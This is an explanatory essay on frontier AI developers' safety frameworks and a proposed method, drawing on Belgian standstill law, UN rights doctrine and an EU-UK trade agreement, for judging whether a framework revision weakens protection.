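# Which revisions of frontier AI safety frameworks would have failed a non-regression test?

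## What are frontier safety frameworks, and what would it mean for one to regress?

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it will look for in its most advanced models and which protective measures it will take if it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Developers first adopted these frameworks voluntarily, and each can revise its own.

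METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that year. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at an AI summit in Seoul to write frameworks, and four more have since joined them. By December 2025, twelve had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks define thresholds of dangerous capability and eight include conditions for halting a model's development.

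### How a framework works

A complete framework has five parts: a category of risk to track, a threshold within that category, an evaluation of whether a model has reached the threshold, a safeguard that the threshold triggers, and a rule for what happens if the safeguard is missing. OpenAI's original framework of December 2023 contains all five, and its treatment of biological weapons is a convenient example.

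OpenAI (2023) tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. A tracked category is one that the framework commits the developer to measure. The company had no standing duty to measure other risks, but it undertook to keep looking for categories it had missed.

OpenAI defined four levels for CBRN. At Low, a model is about as useful to a weapon-maker as a textbook or a search engine. At Medium, it gives real help to experts. A model reaches High if it enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or if it helps anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, to create a CBRN threat. Critical covers more severe cases, such as a model that could run the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without a human. Each level is a capability threshold if reaching it triggers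 safeguards. OpenAI said it set the High threshold at beginners because including them greatly increases the number of people who could make such a weapon, and because biological and chemical weapons have lower material requirements than nuclear ones.

Other developers set similar thresholds but word them differently. Anthropic's 2025 threshold, which METR reproduces, covered models that could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. It is not obvious which of the two thresholds a given model would cross first, because a degree involves more training than one course but may be in physics, and deploying a weapon is harder than making one.

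A threshold has no effect unless someone tests whether a model has reached it. OpenAI promised to test the most dangerous version of the model it could produce, with no safeguards switched on, including copies its own staff had fine-tuned for the misuse in question. This would give the pre-mitigation score. It would then run the same tests with safeguards in place to get the post-mitigation score. OpenAI would run these tests before, during and after training, and whenever there was a major algorithmic breakthrough or "effective compute" had more than doubled.

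Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a developer uses three times as much computation, and its methods get three times as much out of each unit, effective compute grows ninefold; Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the same figures in an example. The measure matters because it determines when models are tested. A ninefold increase contains three doublings, so OpenAI's rule would call for about three rounds of tests. The fourfold trigger in Anthropic's 2024 version would call for one, unless that version's separate six-month limit came first.

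Suppose the tests put the model at High. Safeguards come next, meaning measures that reduce the risk, and for biological weapons they have to stop two things: misuse of the model by its customers and theft of the model itself. OpenAI's 2023 text left the choice of measures largely open. Anthropic (2026), on the page where it logs changes to its policy, gives a fuller picture in plans dating from October 2024. Against misuse the company planned to:

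- control who gets access, and with which restrictions;
- screen requests and answers in real time with classifiers, which are models trained to spot dangerous content;
- scan conversations afterwards with a cheap model that passes anything suspicious to a stronger one;
- detect and patch jailbreaks, the tricks by which users get round a model's restrictions.

Theft is a separate worry because anyone who copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, can run it without the developer's classifiers. Anthropic's planned protections included requiring several people to authorise access to the weights and using decoy files of fake weights to catch intruders.

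Some developers rate such protection on a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Its five levels, SL1 to SL5, describe how capable an attacker the protection can withstand, from amateurs at SL1 to the most capable states at SL5. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic names SL4 as the likely industry-wide standard once a model could stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists in designing such weapons.

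The last component is a rule for what happens when a safeguard is missing. OpenAI would deploy only models with a post-mitigation score of Medium or below, and would develop further only those with a post-mitigation score of High or below. In the supposed case, the company may therefore keep training its model, with tighter security against theft, but may not release it unless added safeguards bring the score down to Medium on a retest. If a later version scores Critical even with its safeguards on, the company must stop developing it further.

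This is a pause commitment, a promise not to train or release a model until the required safeguards are in place. Anthropic made one too. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, the company committed in its first RSP to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate measures in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a commitment of this kind.

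A pause commitment puts a company at the greatest disadvantage when its rivals carry on, so some frameworks include a competitor clause, which lets a developer lower its safeguards if rivals proceed without comparable ones. The collective-action argument for such a clause, which Anthropic makes in its 2026 policy, is that if a careful company stops alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful company loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. A developer can get a related effect by making its strict promises conditional from the start. Anthropic now commits to delaying a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

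Nobody can tell from the text of such provisions alone which safeguards will apply next year, because that depends on other companies. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to determine whether the relevant situation has arisen.

### The versions

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe their frameworks as living documents, which is reasonable because developers need to be able to correct their first guesses. OpenAI, for example, called its own 2023 thresholds speculative. But a developer that can correct its framework can also loosen it, more or less alone. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in the company's governance, but the policy gives no outsider a veto.

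This test covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind because they have the longest record of superseded versions to compare with newer ones. In METR's list of twelve frameworks, only theirs have a version number. Google DeepMind and Anthropic also keep dated lists of their versions on their sites.

| Framework | Version | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 | 19 September 2023 |
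| | 2.0 | 15 October 2024 |
| | 2.1 | 31 March 2025 |
| | 2.2 | 14 May 2025 |
| | 3.0 | 24 February 2026 |
| | 3.1 | 2 April 2026 |
| | 3.2 | 29 April 2026 |
| | 3.3 | 26 May 2026 |
| | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Beta | 18 December 2023 |
| | 2 | April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 | 17 May 2024 |
| | 2.0 | 4 February 2025 |
| | 3.0 | 22 September 2025 |
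| | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 |

The Anthropic entries are complete to August 2026 and the Google DeepMind entries to late July. There are fifteen texts and twelve revisions in total, and eight of the revisions are Anthropic's. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The OpenAI revision tested here is from April 2025.

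Version numbers and developers' own descriptions are poor guides to how much a framework changed. Anthropic calls version 2.2 of its framework a minor revision. It changed only one footnote, but as a result one of Anthropic's security standards no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees able to steal a model.

### What counts as a regression

A revision regresses when it provides weaker protection than the text it replaces. A non-regression test checks the new text against that earlier text, which is called the baseline. Protection can weaken in any of a framework's five parts. The developer can drop a risk category, raise a threshold so that a model must be more dangerous before the framework requires action, test less often, require weaker safeguards, or replace a ban on release with a statement of intent. Most large revisions weaken some protections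 and strengthen others, so the result also depends on how strict the test is and whether the baseline is the last version or the strongest one ever published.

Protection can mean what the developer promises in its framework, what it does in practice, or how much risk remains with its safeguards in place. Any of these can get worse while the others stay the same.

A framework's text can regress even if the company's practice does not. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP, it admitted to several shortfalls, including finishing its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline and running some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged that the risk from this was minimal, and in the new version it lengthened the interval to six months. That change weakened the written duty as soon as the new version took effect, whether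 or not the company's testing became less careful.

A company can also do more than its framework requires. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. The RSP required such a report only for models past a certain threshold in automated AI research, and Anthropic had determined that this model was not past it. It published the report because it had promised to when it launched the previous model. In a larger example that November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to work on safeguards. He described the delay as proactive and said no safety incident had prompted it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

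Remaining risk depends on things that no framework controls, such as how capable the models have become, who is trying to misuse them and what other developers release. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The danger had grown without any change to the wording of the threshold. Anthropic now assesses remaining risk in a separate series of documents, including its *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers it threat by threat. If Anthropic's argument about competitors is right, a developer could promise less and leave the world safer, because it would keep its place at the frontier.

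The test in the following sections judges a framework's text, partly because outsiders can see it. Anyone can compare two dated versions, whereas knowledge of practice comes largely from developers' own accounts, and estimates of remaining risk depend heavily on judgement. Anthropic said of Opus 4.6 that confidently ruling out the research threshold was getting harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

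Another reason to judge only the text is that a written commitment is harder to drop unnoticed. Amodei's delay lasts only as long as Anthropic's management wants it to, while a duty in the RSP lasts until the company publishes a new version and logs the change, so others can see what it gave up and ask why. Because the test covers only the text, a failed revision does not by itself prove that anyone became less safe, and a company whose revision passes may still be careless in practice.

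## How can non-regression be turned into a test with a verdict?

Governments promised not to lower existing protections long before AI developers published safety frameworks, and lawyers have had to work out what such promises forbid. A non-regression test could use wording from Belgian constitutional law, United Nations human rights doctrine or a trade agreement.

Article 23 of the Belgian constitution guarantees everyone a life "in conformity with human dignity" (quoted in English in Schoukens, *The Right to Social Security in the Belgian Constitution*, 2016). Belgian courts derive from it a "standstill" rule, which prohibits legislators from "substantially reducing, without adequate justification, the level of protection previously afforded" (PwC Legal, *No U-turn on LEZ*, 2025). The justification must relate to the public interest.

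The United Nations Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights monitors a treaty on rights such as housing and health care. In 1990 it wrote in its General Comment No. 3 that "any deliberately retrogressive measures" would require "the most careful consideration", and that states would need to justify them fully "by reference to the totality of the rights" in the treaty.

The trade agreement between the European Union and the United Kingdom forbids either side to "weaken or reduce" its labour and social protection "below the levels in place at the end of the transition period" (the end of 2020). The ban covers only weakening "in a manner affecting trade or investment", which the legal scholar Tamara Hervey singles out as the crucial part.

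All of these wordings compare a new rule with an older one, so a test needs a baseline. Under the Belgian rule, small reductions do not count, and a good reason can excuse larger ones. The UN committee requires the government that lowers the protection to give that reason. The trade agreement defines the level of protection as what a party's law provides "overall" in each area, such as health and safety at work, which suggests that a government may offset a weaker rule with a stronger one in the same area. The agreement's condition about trade cannot be used here because it concerns effects, which cannot be determined from a text.

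These doctrines bind states and have no authority over AI companies, so a test can only borrow their ideas. The few statutes that govern framework revisions have their own rules. Even for states, the UN doctrine had a modest start. Its key phrase appeared in a single sentence of the General Comment, according to *Unwinding Retrogression*, a law article on the doctrine's history.

The test has five steps. The person applying it (the coder) chooses a baseline, splits the baseline and the revision into single obligations, codes each obligation for seven features, marks it as stronger, weaker, unchanged or not comparable, and applies a strict, aggregate or justified test to reach a verdict.

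### Choosing the baseline

A court case in Brussels shows why the baseline should include promises that have not yet taken effect. In 2022 the regional government scheduled a ban on older diesel and petrol vehicles for January 2025, but in March 2025 it postponed the ban to the end of 2026. It argued that this only preserved the status quo, because the ban had never applied. According to PwC Legal, the Constitutional Court rejected that argument and held that the most recent duly adopted rule sets the legal standard, whether or not it has been put into practice. The court suspended the postponement in September 2025 but has not yet ruled on whether to annul it.

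Much of a framework consists of promises about capabilities that no model had when the developer wrote it. If a developer deletes the safeguards it had promised for a future model, the safeguards on existing models stay the same, but the coder still marks the obligation as weaker. The trade agreement likewise counts an environmental target as part of the existing level of protection even if the date for meeting it is in the future.

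The natural baseline is the previous version, but this lets a developer give up a lot in small steps. Suppose a developer edits one promise three times, and the coder follows the Belgian idea of significance and treats a weakening as minor if it affects only one feature of the obligation.

| Version | Text | Against the previous version | Against the high-water mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An outside auditor will test every new model before release. | | |
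| 2 | An outside auditor will test every substantially more capable model before release. | Minor: fewer models | Minor: one feature weaker |
| 3 | An auditor from outside the development team will test every substantially more capable model before release. | Minor: no outsider needed | Fails: two features weaker |
| 4 | An auditor from outside the development team will test every substantially more capable model within 30 days of release. | Minor: later test | Fails: three features weaker |

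The developer could give a respectable reason for each edit. Small updates rarely need a full audit, in-house auditors know the systems better, and testing after release can draw on how customers use the model. But under version 4, the developer can release a powerful model before any auditor has tested it, and never has to let an outsider test it. Comparing version 4 with the high-water mark, the strongest form each obligation has ever had, shows how far the commitment has weakened, because the mark stays at version 1. A coder who treated no change as minor would have caught each edit as it was made, but would also have failed a harmless one.

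The high-water mark can combine parts of different versions into a standard that nobody ever published. If one version requires quick tests every three months and the next requires thorough tests once a year, a careless coder will demand thorough tests every three months. It is better to keep each version's obligation whole and, where neither is stronger, to compare the new text with both. The high-water mark also counts old failures again, so once version 3 has failed, version 4 would fail even if the developer had only corrected a spelling mistake.

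A coder therefore needs both baselines, the previous version to identify which revision lost something and the high-water mark to measure how much the developer has given up in total. If the first version were the permanent baseline, a developer could drop everything it had added since and still pass, although a fixed date, as in the trade agreement, would be simpler.

### Splitting and coding the texts

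Developers often put several obligations in one sentence. OpenAI's 2023 promise about when to test its models contains several, because the company could drop one of the occasions for testing and keep the rest. Splitting them prevents a gain from hiding a loss. If a developer used to test for cyber capabilities every three months and now tests for cyber and biological capabilities every six, the change is hard to judge as a whole. Coding the two obligations separately shows that the cyber obligation is weaker and the biological one is new.

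The coder then looks at seven features of each obligation. The edits in the last column are invented.

| Feature | What the coder asks | An edit that weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which models, risks and activities does it cover? | "All models" becomes "publicly released models" |
| Trigger | What brings the duty into force? | A doubling of effective compute becomes a fourfold rise |
| Safeguard | What must the developer do? | Two people must approve access to the weights; now one |
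| Timing | By when, or how often? | "Before release" becomes "within 30 days of release" |
| Bindingness | Can the developer decide otherwise? | "Will" becomes "aims to" |
| Outside checking | Can anyone outside the company verify it? | A public report becomes an internal record |
| Consequence of breach | What happens if the developer falls short? | "Will halt training" becomes "will review the matter" |

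To mark an obligation, the coder asks what a developer could do and still comply. Let C(old) be the set of everything a developer could do without breaking the old obligation, and C(new) the same for the new one. There are four possible results:

- if C(new) lies inside C(old) and is smaller, the obligation is stronger, because it rules out more;
- if C(old) lies inside C(new) and is smaller, the obligation is weaker;
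- if the two sets are the same, the obligation is unchanged;
- if each set contains something that the other lacks, the two are not comparable.

For example, a developer that tests every three months also satisfies a duty to test every six, but the reverse is not true, so changing the interval from three months to six weakens the obligation. Deleting an obligation is the extreme case of weakening, because it no longer restricts the developer at all. By the same logic, adding a new obligation counts as strengthening.

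Some pairs are not comparable because the developer has changed the kind of promise it makes. General Comment No. 3 distinguishes obligations of conduct, which require particular steps, from obligations of result, which require an outcome. If the old text requires two people to approve any access to the weights, and the new one requires security good enough to defeat a dishonest employee, a company could meet either requirement without meeting the other. Redrawn capability thresholds raise a harder version of this problem, which the next section covers.

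### How binding are the words?

Whether a commitment is binding is the hardest feature to code, because a confident sentence can still leave the developer free to do as it likes. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) approaches this problem through affordance theory, a theory from psychology about what objects let people do. In the paper's example, a football makes a game possible, but only for someone who finds the ball, can play, and lives among others who want to play.

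The researchers treated OpenAI's April 2025 framework as an object of this kind. On their scale, a text can request or demand an action. It can also encourage, discourage, refuse or allow something that people want to do. "Demand" and "refuse" are the strongest codes because nobody can work around them. The researchers coded what each provision meant for one of three decision-makers: OpenAI's chief executive or a person he designates, the Safety Advisory Group of company leaders who recommend safeguards, and the board's Safety and Security Committee.

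The researchers coded the chief executive's power to "approve or reject" the advisory group's recommendations, for instance, as allowing him to reject them. They coded the provision that the board "may reverse a decision" as a request that it step in when needed. The only "refuse" in their tables favours the chief executive. OpenAI wrote that the advisory group cannot "filibuster", so the group cannot delay a decision by not taking part.

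They found no demands in the framework. By their reading, it requests evaluations in three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and does not prioritize 21 of the 24 risk categories in a list from MIT. It encourages the release of models with Medium capabilities for severe harm, and it allows the chief executive to release more dangerous ones, especially if other developers have done so. They concluded that the framework guarantees no risk mitigation.

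The most valuable part of this work for a non-regression test is its attention to who can set a duty aside and who could stop them, but its scale is too coarse. Coggins and colleagues argue that the framework demands nothing partly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", and by that standard no voluntary framework could demand anything. A coder would classify both "We will not release" and "we aim not to release" as requests, and so would miss a change from the first to the second, which is one of the most important edits a developer can make.

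The researchers also studied only one version of the framework, so they measured how strong it was, not whether it had weakened. They coded it as encouraging release at Medium because OpenAI had removed the labels "low" and "medium", which it said played no operational part in its work. OpenAI's 2023 text already permitted release at Medium, so a coder comparing the two versions would not count the permission itself as a loss. The researchers' label "allow" has a similar limit because it covers both unconditional and conditional choices. OpenAI said it would lower its safeguards in response to a rival only if it met conditions such as publicly acknowledging the change. The researchers quote these conditions in a note but do not record them in their coding. They say they also left out actors outside the company and did not systematically study how the framework interacts with regulation and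 geopolitics.

A coder can keep their question about who decides and grade the wording more finely:

1. a firm duty ("will", "must") with no exception;
2. a duty that a named person or a stated condition can lift;
3. a statement of intent ("aims to", "expects to");
4. an option ("may", "could include").

Any move down this list is a weakening. The coder has to read the whole document before grading a sentence, because a firm "will" on one page drops to the second grade if another page lets the chief executive decide otherwise.

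### From marks to a verdict

Under the strict test, a revision fails if any obligation is weaker, so two coders who agree on the marks will agree on the verdict. If no obligation is weaker but some are not comparable, there is no verdict. The test is disproportionate, because a later deadline for a progress report fails a revision just as the loss of a pause commitment does.

Under the aggregate test, a revision fails only if its losses outweigh its gains across the whole document. The coder gives each obligation a weight, scores it +1 if stronger, −1 if weaker and 0 if unchanged, and adds up the weighted scores. A negative total is a fail. If a developer adds three reporting duties and drops its pause commitment, and each has a weight of one, the total is 3 − 1 = 2 and the revision passes. If the pause commitment has a weight of five instead, the total is 3 − 5 = −2 and the revision fails.

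The two texts don't show which weight is right, but the coder can report the weight at which the verdict changes. Here the revision fails if the pause commitment is worth more than three reporting duties, and readers can judge whether it is. If some obligations can't be compared, the coder can count them all as gains, then all as losses, and trust the verdict only if it stays the same. The aggregate test also depends on how finely obligations are split, because a reporting duty split into six parts earns six points. The coder must therefore split both texts equally finely.

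The justified test allows a weakening if it meets three conditions. The developer must publish evidence for its reason by the date of the revision. The change must be necessary, meaning that no narrower edit would solve the problem. A substitute obligation, at least as binding, must cover the same risk. The substitute may be in a different document if the public can read it.

The first two conditions follow the reasoning in the Brussels case. The region had defended its postponement as a way to protect poorer households, which would struggle to afford a new vehicle. The court found no concrete evidence that these households owned most of the worst-polluting vehicles, and it pointed out that they are also the most vulnerable to dirty air. It also objected that the postponement was general. The applicants had suggested narrower measures, such as targeted exemptions or help with the cost of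 a new vehicle.

The Brussels region also warned that it would isolate itself economically if it went ahead alone, because Flanders had postponed its own restrictions and Wallonia had abandoned its plan. AI companies make similar arguments. The court suspended the postponement anyway. In a later case about denying financial assistance to vulnerable groups, a Belgian court again found "a significant and unjustified reduction", according to *Protecting Human Dignity* (2026), an account of the ruling by the campaign group VIVAT International.

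The requirement for a substitute safeguard draws on General Comment No. 3, in which the UN committee says every state has a "minimum core obligation" to secure at least the essential level of each right. A state that blames a lack of resources for falling short must show that it has made every effort to use the resources it has. By analogy, a developer may replace one safeguard with another but may not leave the risk unaddressed.

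### Bad commitments and hindsight

One objection to any non-regression rule is that it locks in mistakes. Some of the developers' first guesses were bound to be wrong, and the strict test would fail a developer for correcting them. It could also give companies a reason to promise less in the first place, if they expect criticism for every retreat.

The justified test resolves most of this. Suppose a developer has promised to give every model a multiple-choice biology quiz, but all its recent models get nearly full marks, so the quiz no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones. The developer drops the quiz, publishes the scores, explains why harder questions would not help, and commits to a trial in which beginners attempt laboratory tasks with the model's help. That revision passes, but it would have failed all three conditions if the developer had dropped the quiz and said only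 that the science of evaluation is evolving.

The complaint is partly right, because collecting evidence and designing a substitute take work that a company can avoid by never making the promise. The UN committee accepted a similar trade-off when it gave states flexibility over how quickly they improve but asked them to justify any deliberate step back. Failing the test also has much lighter consequences for a developer than for the Brussels region. A court can suspend a law, but a developer can publish its revision anyway and accept the criticism.

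Hindsight is a more awkward problem for a test applied years later. A coder who knows that OpenAI rated a model Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026 may take a 2025 edit to a cyber obligation more seriously than anyone did at the time. Knowing that a company later dropped a commitment entirely may also lead a coder to see the first small edit as part of a plan.

The remedy is to code only what a well-informed reader could have known on the day of the revision: the two texts, any earlier versions, the developer's published reasons, and the public evidence up to that date. A revision that weakened a safeguard without evidence therefore fails the justified test even if later research proves the company right, and one backed by good evidence passes even if that evidence is later refuted.

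People cannot forget what they know, so the procedure also calls for two coders who work separately and then compare their marks. They should publish their disagreements and report their rate of agreement, corrected for chance. If each coder marks a fifth of the obligations as weaker, they will agree on 68 per cent of them by chance (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68), so 90 per cent agreement is only about two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Two coders can also share the same hindsight, so it helps if one of them has not followed the company closely. A single reader can respect the cut-off date but has no second coder to check the marks, and should leave close calls undecided.

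## How can protection be compared when the thresholds have been redrawn?

An obligation is easy to mark as weaker or stronger when the new text contains a recognisable version of it. Thresholds are harder to compare because a developer may replace two with one, place it somewhere between them, and attach a different safeguard to it. A coder who matches the texts line by line will find two deletions and one addition, which reveals little about whether protection fell.

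When thresholds have been redrawn, it works better to compare what each version of a framework requires of the same model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes "if-then commitments" as a key part of these frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research organisation SaferAI, treats each commitment as a pair of thresholds. If a measure of risk reaches the first, a measure of how well the safeguards work must reach the second. A framework made of such pairs is a mathematical function that gives, for any level of capability, the safeguards the developer must have in place.

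### Protection as a function

Let f(c, s) be the strength of the safeguards that a framework requires for a model with capability c at stage s, where the stages are training, internal use by the developer, and release. The requirements for the same model can differ by stage. For a model at the High threshold, OpenAI's 2025 framework, as METR quotes it, requires security controls during development and safeguards against severe harm before release. At the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards against severe harm during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model.

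A revision passes the strict test only if

f_new(c, s) ≥ f_old(c, s) for every c and every s.

If the new function is lower at some points and higher at none, the revision is worse. If it is lower at some points and higher at others, the revision is mixed, but it still fails the strict test because the developer may now protect some models less than before.

A coder who treats a redrawn threshold as a single obligation often cannot compare it with the old one. Treating each level of capability as a separate obligation settles some of these comparisons and lets the coder see where protection was lost. "Not comparable" is then the right mark only when the coder cannot place both texts on the same scale.

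A real framework needs one such function for each category of risk. Protection against theft and protection against misuse also need separate functions, because a developer could strengthen one while weakening the other.

Suppose that capability in one category runs from 0 to 100. The old text requires safeguards of strength 1 from 40 and strength 3 from 70. The new text has a single threshold at 55 and requires strength 2 from there. All of these requirements apply at the same stage.

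| Capability | Old strength | New strength | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 40 to 54 | 1 | 0 | Falls |
| 55 to 69 | 1 | 2 | Rises |
| 70 and above | 3 | 2 | Falls |

The revision fails the strict test because safeguards are no longer required for a model at 45, and weaker ones than before are enough for a model at 80.

For the aggregate test, the coder adds up the protection at every step of the scale. If the scale has 100 one-point steps, the old text scores 30 × 1 + 30 × 3 = 120 and the new one scores 45 × 2 = 90, so the revision fails again. But suppose the developer's best model is at 50 and the developer expects its next models to fall between 50 and 70. Over that range, the old text scores 20 × 1 = 20 and the new one scores 15 × 2 = 30, so the revision passes.

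Both sums are correct, and they differ only in weighting. The first weights every point on the scale equally, while the second gives no weight to points outside the range where the developer expects its next models to fall. If the points from 55 to 69 count more than three times as much as the others, the revision also comes out ahead over the whole scale.

There is a decent case for the narrow range, because the safeguards at 55 will apply to the next release, whereas the developer can rewrite the framework again before any model reaches 70. But a mistake in the upper part of the framework would probably do the most harm. The narrow range also depends on a forecast, usually the developer's own, and a model may turn out more capable than anyone forecast. A coder should therefore publish both sums and not treat a pass on the narrow range as sufficient.

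Another weakness of the sums is that they treat strengths as quantities. Strength 3 is stronger than strength 2, but nobody has shown that it is one and a half times as strong. Suppose the coder decides that the step from 1 to 2 is much larger than the step from 2 to 3, and gives the three strengths the values 1, 5 and 6. The order has not changed, but the old text now scores 30 × 1 + 30 × 6 = 210 and the new one 45 × 5 = 225, so the revision passes when strengths are summed over the whole scale. The strict test avoids this problem because it uses only the order.

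### Six ways to redraw a threshold

The cases in this table are invented.

| Redrawing | Old text | New text | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Strength 3 once a model can do a junior AI researcher's job | Strength 2 at that point, and strength 3 once it doubles the pace of research | Falls between the two points |
| Merging | Strength 1 if a model can find software flaws, and strength 3 if it can run a whole cyberattack | Strength 3 if it can find software flaws | Rises between the two points |
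| Moving | Safeguards once a model solves 20 per cent of a set of hacking tasks | Safeguards at 50 per cent | Falls from 20 to 49 per cent |
| Vaguer words | Safeguards once a model solves 50 per cent of the hacking tasks | Safeguards once it "substantially helps" attackers | Unclear |
| Scoring before safeguards instead of after | No release if the risk score is above 40 with safeguards on | Safeguards from a fixed list if the capability score is above 40 with safeguards off | Depends on how well the listed safeguards work |
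| Moving a category elsewhere | The framework covers election manipulation at all three stages | A usage policy forbids customers to attempt it | Falls during training and internal use |

Splitting or merging thresholds can either raise or lower protection. In the table, the developer that splits its threshold lowers protection, but it would have raised it by leaving strength 3 where it was and adding strength 2 below it. The merger in the table only raises protection, whereas the merger in the numerical example lowers it at both ends. Anthropic split its AI research threshold in March 2025 and Google DeepMind merged two cyber thresholds that September, but neither fact alone shows whether protection rose or fell.

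A rise in the threshold from 20 to 50 per cent is easy to judge if the tasks stay the same. If the developer also switches to easier tasks, a model might reach 50 per cent on the new set before it reaches 20 per cent on the old one.

A developer can also move a threshold without changing the number, by shifting the burden of proof. Suppose the threshold is 70 and the tests have a margin of error of 10 points. A developer that must act when it cannot rule out that a model has reached 70 will act at a measured score of 60, while one that must act only when it has shown that the model has reached 70 will wait for a score of 80. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that further tests would show their models had crossed a threshold, so this difference can matter in practice.

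Some thresholds move without any revision. If a framework requires safeguards when a model gives more help than "widely available" models, the threshold rises each time somebody releases a better model. The function then has a third input, the state of the rest of the market, and a coder has to fix that input before comparing two versions. OpenAI's 2025 biological threshold avoids this by comparing the model with the tools available in 2021.

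A change from scoring models after safeguards to scoring them before is harder to judge, because the two texts measure different things. Suppose a model scores 80 with its safeguards off, under the invented rules in the table. If the developer installs every safeguard on the list, but testers get round them and the model still scores 60, only the new text permits release. If the developer skips the list and uses its own method to bring the score down to 30, only the old text permits release.

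Each text therefore allows something that the other rules out. The old text requires a result and the new one requires specific safeguards, so they can't be compared unless someone has measured how well those safeguards work. If the safeguards always brought a model's score down to 40 or less, the new text would be at least as strong. Neither approach is obviously better, because a score taken after safeguards depends on how well testers tried to break them, and a fixed list depends on the judgment of the people who wrote it. OpenAI made a change of roughly this kind in 2025.

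When a developer moves a category to another document, the framework's own protection for that category drops to zero. The coder then has to check which stages the other document covers and whom it binds. A usage policy, for example, binds customers, so it doesn't restrict how the developer's own staff use a model before release. It also matters whether old versions of the other document stay public. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers report changes to their frameworks, examines Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a companion to its RSP. The compliance framework's changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the three earlier texts are no longer on the site that hosts it, so readers cannot check Anthropic's account of what it changed.

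### Vague thresholds

A vague threshold covers a range of points on the scale rather than a single one. Suppose the old text requires safeguards once a model solves 50 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and the new one requires them when a model "substantially helps" attackers. One expert might put that point at 35 per cent of the tasks and another at 70. A coder can reach a verdict only if the whole range lies on one side of the old threshold, and here it lies on both. Depending on whose reading is right, the revision may have added safeguards for a model at 40 per cent or removed them for one at 60.

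A vague threshold can be weaker than the precise one it replaced in some cases and stronger in others. The developer interprets its own framework, so it can choose the most convenient reading and wait until a model solves 70 per cent of the listed tasks. If the developer's reading is always accepted, the vague threshold is weaker. But it can also catch a model that the precise one misses. A model might solve only 30 per cent of the listed tasks and still be very good at something the list leaves out, such as writing convincing messages that trick employees into giving up their passwords. The old text let the developer release that model without safeguards, but under the new text the developer would struggle to explain why this ability did not count as substantial help. The coder should mark the threshold as not comparable and record that outsiders can now check less.

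*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) quotes British government guidance that recommends defining thresholds so that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met them. Two versions of a framework can be compared if both meet this standard, because observers can then agree on what each requires of a given model. Otherwise, two honest coders can disagree about the same revision. Many thresholds probably fail this standard. The non-profit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, found that recent frameworks from five leading developers "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds".

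A threshold with numbers in it can still be ambiguous. Anthropic's February 2026 threshold for AI research was defined as compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic later acknowledged that this could mean doubling either the pace at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers, and in April it specified the first.

### Evidence that helps

The most direct aid to comparison would be a crosswalk, a table that matches each old threshold with whatever now covers the same models. It would list the safeguards required under each version and leave a blank where nothing replaced the old requirement. The developer is best placed to write one because it knows what it meant by both texts.

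Zhu, working from outside the companies, built something close to a crosswalk between old and new versions. The study covers 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and four other developers. Zhu labelled each commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added. Of the changes traced, 75 per cent weakened or removed a commitment.

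That figure needs some care, partly because Zhu coded any commitment that moved in both directions at once as weakened and flagged it as mixed. This rule suits a strict test, but it would put the numerical example above in the same category as a plain deletion. In addition, a language model from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and spot-checked the rest, but no second person coded them independently. Three repeat runs agreed closely with one another on the labels (about 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but all three used the same model and could share its mistakes.

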